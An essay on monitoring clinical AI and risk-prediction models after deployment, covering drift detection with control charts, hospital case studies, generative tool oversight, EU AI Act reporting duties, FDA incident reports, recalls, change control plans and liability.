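Successful treatment makes a risk score look less accurate than it is. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts, and early antibiotics prevent shock in half of the 40. In the records, only 20% of the alerts now appear correct, compared with 40% if nobody had acted on them. If the developer then retrains the model on these records, the model will learn that patients like the 20 who were saved are at low risk.

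Lenders can't count their wrong refusals, because an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it.

Monitoring a risk model using only patients who received no extra treatment can mislead a hospital, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Doctors tend to treat the patients with the highest scores, so the untreated ones are mostly at low risk. As doctors come to trust the score, they treat more of the high scorers, and fewer of the remaining patients fall ill even though the model hasn't changed.

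Their solution is to compare untreated patients who have the same score. If 30% of untreated patients with a score of 30% fell ill last year and 45% do now, the model has probably drifted. The comparison is valid if doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and other recorded facts. It also works if doctors use what they see at the bedside, as long as the effect of doing so stays constant. For example, doctors might always treat the sickest patients with a score of 30%, so that only 20% of the others fall ill. A rise from 20% to 35% would still reveal drift.

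Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the pandemic, it raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model, while a version they kept retraining remained well calibrated. The method becomes slower as doctors trust the model more, because if they treat almost every patient with a high score, few untreated ones are left to count.

### Monitoring without reliable outcomes

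| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watching inputs and alert counts | New equipment, missing data or a different mix of patients, often within days | Can't show whether predictions are still right |
| Comparing the output with other models' answers | Cases where the models disagree | The models may share the same error |
| Expert review of a random sample | Errors that the recorded outcomes hide | Takes clinicians' time, and experts disagree |
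| Withholding some alerts at random | Whether alerts are right and whether they help | Some patients miss a useful warning |

Any hospital has the resources to start with input monitoring, but the Clalit case shows that it can raise an alarm over a change of little clinical importance. It can also miss an important change, such as a new treatment that halves the risk of septic shock without changing any of the inputs.

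Stanford HAI describes a version of the second method for software that detects bleeding in the brain. An ensemble of models assesses how uncertain each prediction is, so it can warn the radiologist about a particular scan and track the software over time.

Expert reviewers should include cases without an alert in their sample, to find missed patients, and should judge each case before seeing the score.

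Withholding alerts at random gives the best evidence, because the patients whose alerts are withheld show what would have happened to the others without alerts. Suppose a hospital withholds a tenth of its 200 monthly alerts, or 240 a year. That is enough to estimate the share of alerts that were right to within about 6 percentage points. But if 40% of the alerts are right, about 96 patients a year would develop sepsis without a warning. If timely alerts save one life for every 50 such patients, about two patients a year would die because their alerts were withheld.

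Withholding alerts from some patients to monitor a system that is known to save lives would do far too much harm. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the alerts help, since they also distract nurses and lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital would then be running a trial, which an ethics committee should review and which needs a rule for stopping early. Limiting the trial to patients just above the alert threshold would reduce the danger, but would not show whether alerts help the patients at highest risk. In lending, the losses are mainly financial. A bank can approve a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off and see how many repay.

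Hospital groups can get a similar comparison by launching a system in stages, as Kaiser Permanente did at 19 hospitals in northern California with a score that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals where the alerts were not yet on, and found a 16% lower relative risk of death within 30 days where they were on. But a group can make this comparison only once, so it doesn't help with drift in later years.

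### Telling a real fall from bad luck

Suppose 40% of a score's alerts are right at launch, and it produces 200 alerts a month. A three-sigma chart, a method from factory quality control, raises an alarm when a month's result is more than three standard deviations below the launch figure. The limit is

*p* − 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of alerts that were right at launch and *n* is the number of alerts a month. Here it is 0.40 − 3 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) = 0.296, or 29.6%. In practice, the chart raises an alarm if 59 or fewer of the 200 alerts are right.

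If the model hasn't changed, a month with 59 or fewer correct alerts happens by chance only about once in 60 years. But the chart is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the true share of alerts that are correct falls to 33%, the average month has 66 correct alerts, and the chance of 59 or fewer is about 16%. The chart would then take an average of about six months (1 ÷ 0.16) to signal the decline.

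A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month separately:

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *k* − *x*(*t*)).

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of correct alerts in month *t*, and *C* starts at zero. The reference value *k* is 73, halfway between the 80 correct alerts expected at launch and the 66 expected after the decline. With an alarm threshold of 17, the chart has roughly the same false-alarm rate as the three-sigma chart, but it detects the fall to 33% in about three months on average. In this example, the decline begins in month 3.

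| Month | Correct alerts | Three-sigma chart (alarm at 59 or fewer) | CUSUM total (alarm at 17 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | No alarm | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | No alarm | 0 |
| 3 | 68 | No alarm | 73 − 68 = 5 |
| 4 | 64 | No alarm | 5 + 73 − 64 = 14 |
| 5 | 67 | No alarm | 14 + 73 − 67 = 20: alarm |

Both charts would almost certainly detect a collapse to 20% in its first month. Waiting for outcomes to arrive adds to these waits, and an alarm on either chart could result from a worse model or from better treatment.

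### Small groups and too many alarms

A decline in accuracy takes much longer to detect in a small group. If one ethnic group accounts for 20 of the 200 monthly alerts, the three-sigma limit for that group is 7%, so the chart raises an alarm only if at most one of the 20 alerts is right. The chart would take about 23 years on average to detect a fall from 40% to 33% in the share of alerts that are right. A CUSUM chart designed for the group would take about 20 months, which is still a long time for patients to receive worse care.

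Results for small groups also swing widely by chance. The University Hospital of Bern tracked an intensive care model called BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. A CUSUM chart of the gap in AUROC between men and women briefly crossed its warning limit, then fell back. *A global log for medical AI* attributes the spike to the small number of patients in each 18-day period. Over the whole study, however, the model predicted circulatory failure less well for women (AUROC 0.81) than for men (0.87), a gap the hospital shouldn't dismiss just because one alarm was false.

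At Mount Sinai in New York, a model from Epic predicts how likely patients are to miss their appointments. For evening appointments, the average prediction was 32%, but patients missed 59%. These appointments made up 0.07% of the 2.9 million predictions, so they had almost no effect on the overall figures.

Checking every group on every measure also produces many false alarms. A hospital with 20 systems, five measures for each and six patient groups would have 600 charts. Testing each one monthly at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 30 false alarms a month, and staff would soon stop investigating them. Three-sigma limits would reduce that to about one, but the hospital would detect real declines more slowly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends methods that control the false discovery rate, the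 expected share of alarms that are false. A hospital could accept a rate of 20%, for example, so that about four in five investigations find a real change. It should still investigate any alarm that could mean a patient is in immediate danger.

### What hospitals have found

Some of the most useful checks are simple, such as counting how often an algorithm runs. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 imaging algorithms it developed itself, with more than 10,000 runs a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two whose weekly count dropped to zero. In one case, the label on a type of MRI scan had changed, so the software no longer recognised it. In the other, changes to the technical architecture had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Another model already did the same job, so the team retired the disconnected one. Before the clinic began systematic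 monitoring in 2024, radiologists often discovered such faults when a result was missing.

Other faults emerge only when someone reviews many cases together. A Mayo algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. The annual review found that the size of the images and the thinness of the slices caused the failures. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

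Monitoring in Bern revealed a fault in BEACON that staff could not have seen at the bedside. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent blood test as a sign that doctors were worried. A patient's score could therefore fall because nobody had tested them lately, and a doctor might take the fall as good news. The developers had expected some such effect, but an earlier test, which excluded most cases with old or missing results, had found only a minor one.

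The same three-month pilot confirmed what the doctors had noticed about alarms in the first hour after admission. These made up about a sixth of all alarms, came when a doctor was usually already at the bedside, and were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who got worse. The hospital stopped sending doctors alerts from that hour. This reduces interruptions, but *A global log for medical AI* doesn't report whether it affected patients' health.

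These examples come from large hospitals with their own data scientists. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 working hours over eight to ten months, Scientific American reports. At that rate, auditing 17 algorithms once a year would take nearly 1,000 hours, or about half a full-time job, not counting the time to fix any faults. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* reports that UW Health in Wisconsin holds weekly reviews, and warns that hospitals may treat this work as ordinary IT overhead and expect existing staff to absorb it.

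There is little evidence on which monitoring methods work best. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review covering many industries, found only nine sources that had tested their monitoring in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reaches a similar conclusion for medicine, where the best studies come mainly from rich countries and from radiology. Most American hospitals with predictive AI say they monitor at least some models, but few have published the results.

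### Monitoring generative tools

A written summary has no one outcome that a hospital can count, so the hospital has to monitor quality through feedback, reviews or a second model.

User feedback is an inexpensive way to monitor an AI tool after launch. Hyperscribe turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 comments from its users over three months. Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30% as engineers fixed faults, such as attributing a father's psychiatric history to the patient. This is encouraging, but several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. Users also chose when to comment, so the share of error reports would also fall if clinicians gave up reporting errors.

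The company also tests each new version on 823 cases before release. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the marking criteria, and the computing for seven versions cost about $25,000. The company can test later versions against the same criteria for about $3,600 each. The largest improvement came when the underlying models changed, which suggests that a supplier's update can improve or worsen a tool more than the developer's own work.

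Sampled review finds errors that users miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated 356 notes from an AI scribe. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If a hospital started from that 5.3% rate and reviewed 100 notes a month, a three-sigma control chart would take about four months on average to detect a doubling of serious errors. At ten minutes a note, the reviews would take about 17 hours a month. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write their own brief version of one note in 20 before reading the AI's, which should make omissions easier to spot.

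Many developers use a second language model as a judge because it can score every output. If its scores fall, either the tool has become worse or the judge has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already rated. If the scores for these cases change, the judge has changed. But the fixed cases can't show whether the judge is accurate for new kinds of patients, so clinicians should also review fresh cases, including some that the judge rejected.

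Consistency can also be measured without outcome data. At UC San Diego Health, a language model answers questions about sepsis care for a quality report, and the software runs each question several times. The answers agreed 95% of the time overall, but only 86% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Low agreement shows which answers reviewers should check first.

A tool's users can change as well. Scout, a language model tool at Duke University's hospitals, answers questions about a patient's record with links to the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 867 people started using it in the ten months before its general launch in July 2026, and another 1,768 in the next 29 days. The early users included trial participants and people who had worked with the developers before,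 so their results may not apply to the newcomers. Duke also replaced the option to search a patient's whole record with a two-year limit, which cut costs but could hide an important older note.

Yeh and colleagues measured Scout's use and cost, but not whether its answers stayed accurate. Scout completed about 80,000 tasks in 11 months, for an estimated $131,000 in model fees. Reviewing one task in 20 at ten minutes each would have taken about 670 hours. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring by capability instead of by product. If four tools all summarise records using the same model, one team could monitor summarising for all of them. This would save work, but someone would still have to check each tool's own instructions and data.

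### Pausing and restarting

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to act on it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a monitoring plan at Stanford Health Care specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and what they should do. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes hospitals that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. This combines the right knowledge, but each person can end up waiting for the others to act, so one of them should have the power to pause the system alone. At Michigan, the hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision to pause. A committee may not meet soon enough to do this, though it is well suited to deciding whether to restart a system.

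Kadoury and colleagues explain that when a model on PACS-AI, the Canadian imaging platform, breaches a limit, the hospital returns it to silent mode and tests it again. If the problem remains, the hospital goes back to an earlier version. Reverting works if an update caused the problem, but if the cause was a new virus or scanner, the earlier version will probably fail too, and the hospital has to manage without the model.

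When the Mayo Clinic's artery algorithm worked, specialists took a median of 19 minutes to finish an image, compared with 44 minutes without it. The algorithm runs about 159 times a week, so a complete failure could add as much as 66 hours of work a week. A hospital that has cut staff because of a system may have too few people left to do the work if it switches the system off.

Staff should also save the logs and the exact version before changing anything. They then need to find the patients the fault affected before the alarm, because fixing a score that has been missing cases for three months won't help a patient who went home last week with the wrong diagnosis.

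### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Deployers may supply some of the data. The amended text from Osborne Clarke gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. The Commission was originally supposed to set binding rules on the plan's contents by February 2026. Developers of medical devices can add the required elements to their existing monitoring plans under device law.

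Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than these deadlines:

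| Incident | Deadline after the developer or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The developer may submit an incomplete first report but must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the company normally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead, except for regulated products such as medical devices.

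For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis score contributes to a death, the manufacturer reports it under the Medical Device Regulation, which has similar deadlines. If the same score works much worse for one ethnic group, the manufacturer might also have to report that under the AI Act. This division avoids duplicate reports, but the two authorities may each see only part of the same fault.

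Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer such as a hospital must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer. If the authority finds the system breaks the rules, it can order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days.

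None of this will have much effect until systems become legally high-risk, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Older systems that keep the same design will mostly remain exempt.

### American adverse event reports and recalls

In the United States, a device manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. These rules don't cover software that doesn't meet the definition of a medical device, such as an insurer's prior authorisation tool.

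The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which was designed for physical devices such as pumps and implants. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviews 429 reports about devices that contain AI. It classifies 108 of the incidents as possibly related to the AI, but 148 reports didn't contain enough information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines reports on about 950 devices and concludes that the system is inadequate for assessing their safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so the database has few or no reports on most devices.

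If a device has no incident reports, it may be safe, or nobody may have noticed its errors. A doctor who misses a cancer after the software labeled a scan normal may never link the error to the software. A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to report. If the sensitivity of a sepsis score falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 30 of every 100 patients with sepsis instead of 20. Because it always missed some patients, no single case looks like a malfunction. Only a comparison of rates can reveal the decline, and incident reports can't provide those rates because they don't include the number of patients for whom the system worked.

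The reports are more informative about how people use the devices. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 safety events and found that problems with data entering the system were the most common cause. Only about 7% of the events involved mistakes in use, but these were four times as likely to harm a patient as faults in the device itself.

Recalls provide firmer evidence than incident reports because somebody has confirmed a fault. In the United States, a recall may involve only correcting software, not removing the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls of 60 products among 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by November 2024. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and products without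 reported clinical validation had more recalls. This suggests that better testing before launch would have caught some of the faults, although other differences between the products may explain part of the result.

Publicly traded companies made about half of the products but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but these companies may also have more users and better systems for finding faults. A regulator that punished companies for frequent recalls might therefore discourage thorough searches for faults.

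According to one count in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, only about 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after launch. That is a weak starting point for proposals to rely more on monitoring after approval, such as Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*.

### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

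Retraining a model is often the best answer to drift, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new FDA application. The delay could leave patients with a model that the developer already knows how to improve. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the developer can later make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA had already authorised an early example in 2020, Caption Guidance, which helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

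Under FDA guidance from December 2024, reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts. This example uses the invented sepsis score from the model card:

1. *Description of the changes.* The developer will retrain the model once a year on data from more hospitals. The inputs, the patients and the purpose will stay the same.
2. *Modification protocol.* The developer will test each version on 2,000 sepsis cases and 20,000 other patients whose data it did not use for training. It will release the version only if sensitivity is at least 70%, specificity is at least 90%, and sensitivity hasn't fallen by more than three points in any age group.
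3. *Impact assessment.* The main risks are extra alerts and worse results for small groups. The limits in the protocol address both.

Under the plan, the developer can release the new version if it reaches 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity and passes the age test, but not if it reaches 78% sensitivity and 88% specificity, even if many hospitals would prefer that. Extending the score to children would also need a new application, because the plan covers only adults.

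The EU AI Act similarly counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the developer did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose.

A plan works best for changes that a developer can foresee. Developers writing plans in 2019 would not have included COVID-19, which changed what a fever was likely to indicate. Developers that build on another company's language model have less control, because they can't specify in advance what the supplier will change. A plan also permits updates without requiring them, so a developer can keep using a model whose performance is declining if retraining costs too much.

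The developer's tests don't show how an update will work at a particular hospital. A new version that is better overall may still give higher scores, so the same alert threshold could produce twice as many alerts. The hospital should run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and then choose the threshold again. It should also restart its control charts, because the figure from the original launch no longer applies.

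## Choosing and enforcing legal requirements

A hospital can test an update itself, but it can't make the developer repair one that fails. A job applicant can't even inspect the software that rejected them. Legislators therefore have to decide which safeguards to require, and regulators have to find out who is ignoring them. A rule can look strict but be almost impossible to enforce, as New York City found with its law on hiring software.

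### Seven instruments

| Instrument | What it catches | What it misses | Who pays first | How evasion shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Products that fail their tests | Local failures and later drift | Developer | Advertising promises a diagnosis while the legal papers promise "information" |
| Continuing risk-management duties | Faults the organisation looks for | Faults it would rather not find | Developer and deployer | Near-identical assessments of different systems |
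| Public disclosure | Claims outsiders can disprove | Harm that the required figures don't measure | Whoever must publish | Missing pages or vague figures |
| Individual rights | Errors in cases people challenge | People who never complain | Deployer | Long delays and standard replies |
| Liability | Serious harm a victim can prove | Small losses spread over many people | Whoever the court holds responsible, or their insurer | Contracts that shift all blame to the buyer |
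| Accreditation | Missing policies, committees and training | Bad outputs behind good paperwork | Deployer | Files created just before an inspection |
| Government purchasing rules | Products that fail the buyer's conditions | Products sold only to private buyers | Supplier | Frequent waivers |

Approval is the strongest safeguard against irreversible harm because it happens before a product is used on any patient. It is also the hardest safeguard for small companies to afford. If approval costs $2 million, a developer with 400 hospital customers spends $5,000 per customer, while one with ten spends $200,000. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's growing demands over a product's lifetime create barriers to entry and push hospitals towards vendors that are prepared for regulation. Lower fees would help small companies, but they should still meet the same testing standards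 because their mistakes are just as dangerous to patients.

Companies can also avoid approval by staying just outside the definition of a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. Much of this is legitimate, but a regulator should be suspicious when doctors use an "administrative" tool mainly to choose treatments.

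Liability costs the state little, but it works only to the extent that victims can prove their cases. Suppose a fault causes 200 patients losses of $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. If only one in 20 sues and wins, the developer pays $500,000. A $1 million repair would then cost the developer more than it saved, even though it would save patients $10 million.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices

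On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA's existing methods suit products that stay the same and have a specific use. Testers normally try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that a generative device may accept too many different inputs for this to be practical.

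The FDA's first idea is to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the agency's examples, four of which fit in a small grid.

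| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge an output by what it does, not by how the developer labels it. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the developer added "talk to your doctor" to it. A long conversation can also drift from general information into telling the patient what to do, so testers would have to examine whole conversations. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise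 a bad answer.

The second idea is to test devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors. Nobody examines a doctor on every case they might meet. The developer would first run the finished device, not just the language model inside it, through benchmark tests drawn from ten areas:

- *Safety:* recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, and admitting uncertainty.
- *Clinical skill:* medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and clear communication.
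- *Consistency:* stable answers when a question is reworded, and equal performance across groups of patients.
- *Independent action:* planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a person before an irreversible step.

Too much caution would also count as a failure. A device that sent every patient with a cough to the emergency department would never miss a case of pneumonia, but it would fill the department with people who didn't need to be there. The graders, including any that were language models, would have to be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model.

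"Clinical confirmation" follows the benchmarks. Innolitics lists five methods for it, from least to most rigorous: past cases with real patients' inputs, a silent trial, conversations with actors trained to play patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

The pass mark is harder to set. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The median is a weak standard for software that many hospitals use at once. If each of 100 doctors misses a tenth of strokes, they will miss somewhat different ones, and a second opinion can catch some of them. A device with the same miss rate might overlook the same kind of stroke at every hospital that uses it. A good exam result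 is also weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person, since a doctor who passes has spent years treating patients under supervision.

### More uncertainty in return for later monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the developer monitored it more closely after launch. The developer might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers win FDA authorisation, strongly supports this approach. It argues that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted, whereas a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients. It also argues that the approach lets a company earn revenue before it bears most of the cost.

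Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, but only by exposing patients to them. Suppose a device gives no dangerous answers in a test of 500 cases. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 dangerous answers for every 100,000 patients. If clinicians review a random 1% of answers, an average of about 100 dangerous answers will occur before they find the first. A test of 3,000 cases with no dangerous answers would have lowered the upper limit to about 0.1% before launch.

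The trade is therefore reasonable for advice about a rash, where the patient can usually recover from a mistake, and poor for software that starts stroke treatment. It also needs conditions set in advance: how many outputs the developer must review, what error rate stops sales, and who can enforce the stop. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA may need new powers for its monitoring ideas. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to make up for some uncertainty at approval, but the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

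Monitoring is harder if the device relies on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as the origin of the training data and known failures in health care. Device companies could refer to the file in their own applications. This would help the FDA's reviewers, but not a hospital that can't see the file. Because the file is voluntary, a model developer with many other customers has little reason to prepare one.

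Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't settle which generative tools count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the existing device classes. Formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

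It isn't clear whether a generative device is already on the market. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. But Innolitics points to UpDoc, a device cleared by the FDA in December 2025 that uses a language model to talk to patients. The disagreement may be about definitions, because a fixed protocol underlies UpDoc's conversations.

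### Responses from business and care providers

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device makers, model developers and health systems. The Chamber supports using the framework's two axes as a guide to evidence, but doesn't want them to become a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that sharp category boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. It also rejects the word "competency", arguing that passing a set of tests doesn't make software generally competent, and prefers testing each task the device is meant to perform.

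The objection to "competency" is sound, and the FDA could accept it without changing much, since most of its ten areas already consist of specific tasks. The other two requests conflict, because any criterion clear enough for a company to predict the outcome also reveals the threshold. The FDA could reduce the problem by raising the required evidence in small steps, for example from 500 test cases to 1,000 and then 3,000, so that a company gains little by moving its product just below a threshold.

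Device makers had resisted some monitoring in an earlier FDA consultation. MedTech Dive reports that the trade group MDMA thought "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, might not need monitoring after launch. This overlooks changes in patients, which can make even a fixed model's performance drift, as happened during the pandemic.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, called for oversight based on risk.

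### Who should be liable

Providers are right about what a developer can know, but no developer can see how a particular ward uses its product. In MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, says vendors must supply products that keep working, which in Owens's experience they don't always do, and hospitals must vet the products and use them responsibly. According to RAPS, FDA advisers have disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems are accountable, and some doubted that the agency should be involved at all.

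Whoever controlled the source of an error should be liable for the harm it causes. The developer should pay if a sepsis score misses cases because they trained it on the wrong outcome, and the hospital should pay if it uses an adult score on children despite a warning in the model card. A doctor who followed a wrong output should be liable only if they had the time and information to recognise the mistake. Otherwise the doctor takes the blame for a decision that managers and vendors made. Green objects to human oversight because it shifts blame in this way.

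In the United States, a patient's right to sue over a medical device depends partly on how the FDA authorized it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the design of devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Patients can generally still sue over devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which covers nearly all AI devices. This matters for the FDA's proposed trade because, if Congress created a new approval route that accepted more uncertainty and also blocked lawsuits, injured patients would have neither the protection of strict review nor the right to sue.

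The EU has extended strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not a discriminatory refusal of a loan or job. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some claims over such refusals easier to prove.

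### Hospital-built models and accreditation

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants the agency to require approval for fewer tools. According to Healthcare Dive, he argued in early 2025 that it should return to an older reading of the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempted more software that advises doctors. The FDA's January 2026 guidance moved partway toward that reading. Gottlieb could benefit financially from the change he supports, since he is a partner in a venture capital firm and sits on the board of Tempus AI, which sells medical AI.

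Gottlieb has also made a proposal for models that academic hospitals build themselves, and there is a good case for treating these differently. The hospital has its own patients' data, employs people who can test the model, and can switch it off the same day, much as the Mayo Clinic does with its 17 imaging algorithms. But such a model, like the Dutch tax authority's, has no sceptical outside buyer, so independent review of the test results would be a sensible condition. Any exemption should also end when the model leaves the hospital, because a small rural hospital has different patients and nobody to rebuild the software. RAPS quotes one expert's call to validate generative AI outside academic centres as well, including in community clinics and at home.

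An interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, raises the question of what it would mean for a hospital to give a model local credentials if regulators licensed it somewhat as they license a doctor. Hospitals already check a licensed surgeon's record before letting them operate. Similarly, a hospital would test a model locally for each use and grant permission that expires.

Accreditors could require this without waiting for a new statute. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It covers seven subjects:

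- governance and written policies;
- patients' privacy and transparency;
- data security;
- continuing quality monitoring;
- voluntary, confidential reports of safety incidents;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- staff training.

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. It is useful because it addresses hospitals, which the FDA mostly doesn't regulate, but a hospital could satisfy most of it with committees and documents. If the Joint Commission made it compulsory, its inspectors could choose three systems at random during a visit and ask for each one's sensitivity at that hospital, the date of its last test, and the name of the person who can switch it off. A hospital couldn't prepare those answers overnight, but a small hospital could produce them with help from a larger one.

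### The case for the 2026 retreat

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. In 2026 the legislature replaced these duties with the requirements for notices, explanations, corrections and human review that take effect in January. The EU kept its duties but postponed them.

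Cost was the most common complaint. An employer that spent 80 hours a year assessing each of its five AI systems would need 400 hours, whether or not it found any problems. A large bank would hardly notice, but a housing charity might stop using the software or do the assessment badly. The "reasonable care" standard also left businesses unsure how much testing a court would accept.

The official technical standards for the EU's AI Act weren't ready. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. Without the standards, two developers could interpret "appropriate accuracy" differently and both spend heavily on the wrong tests.

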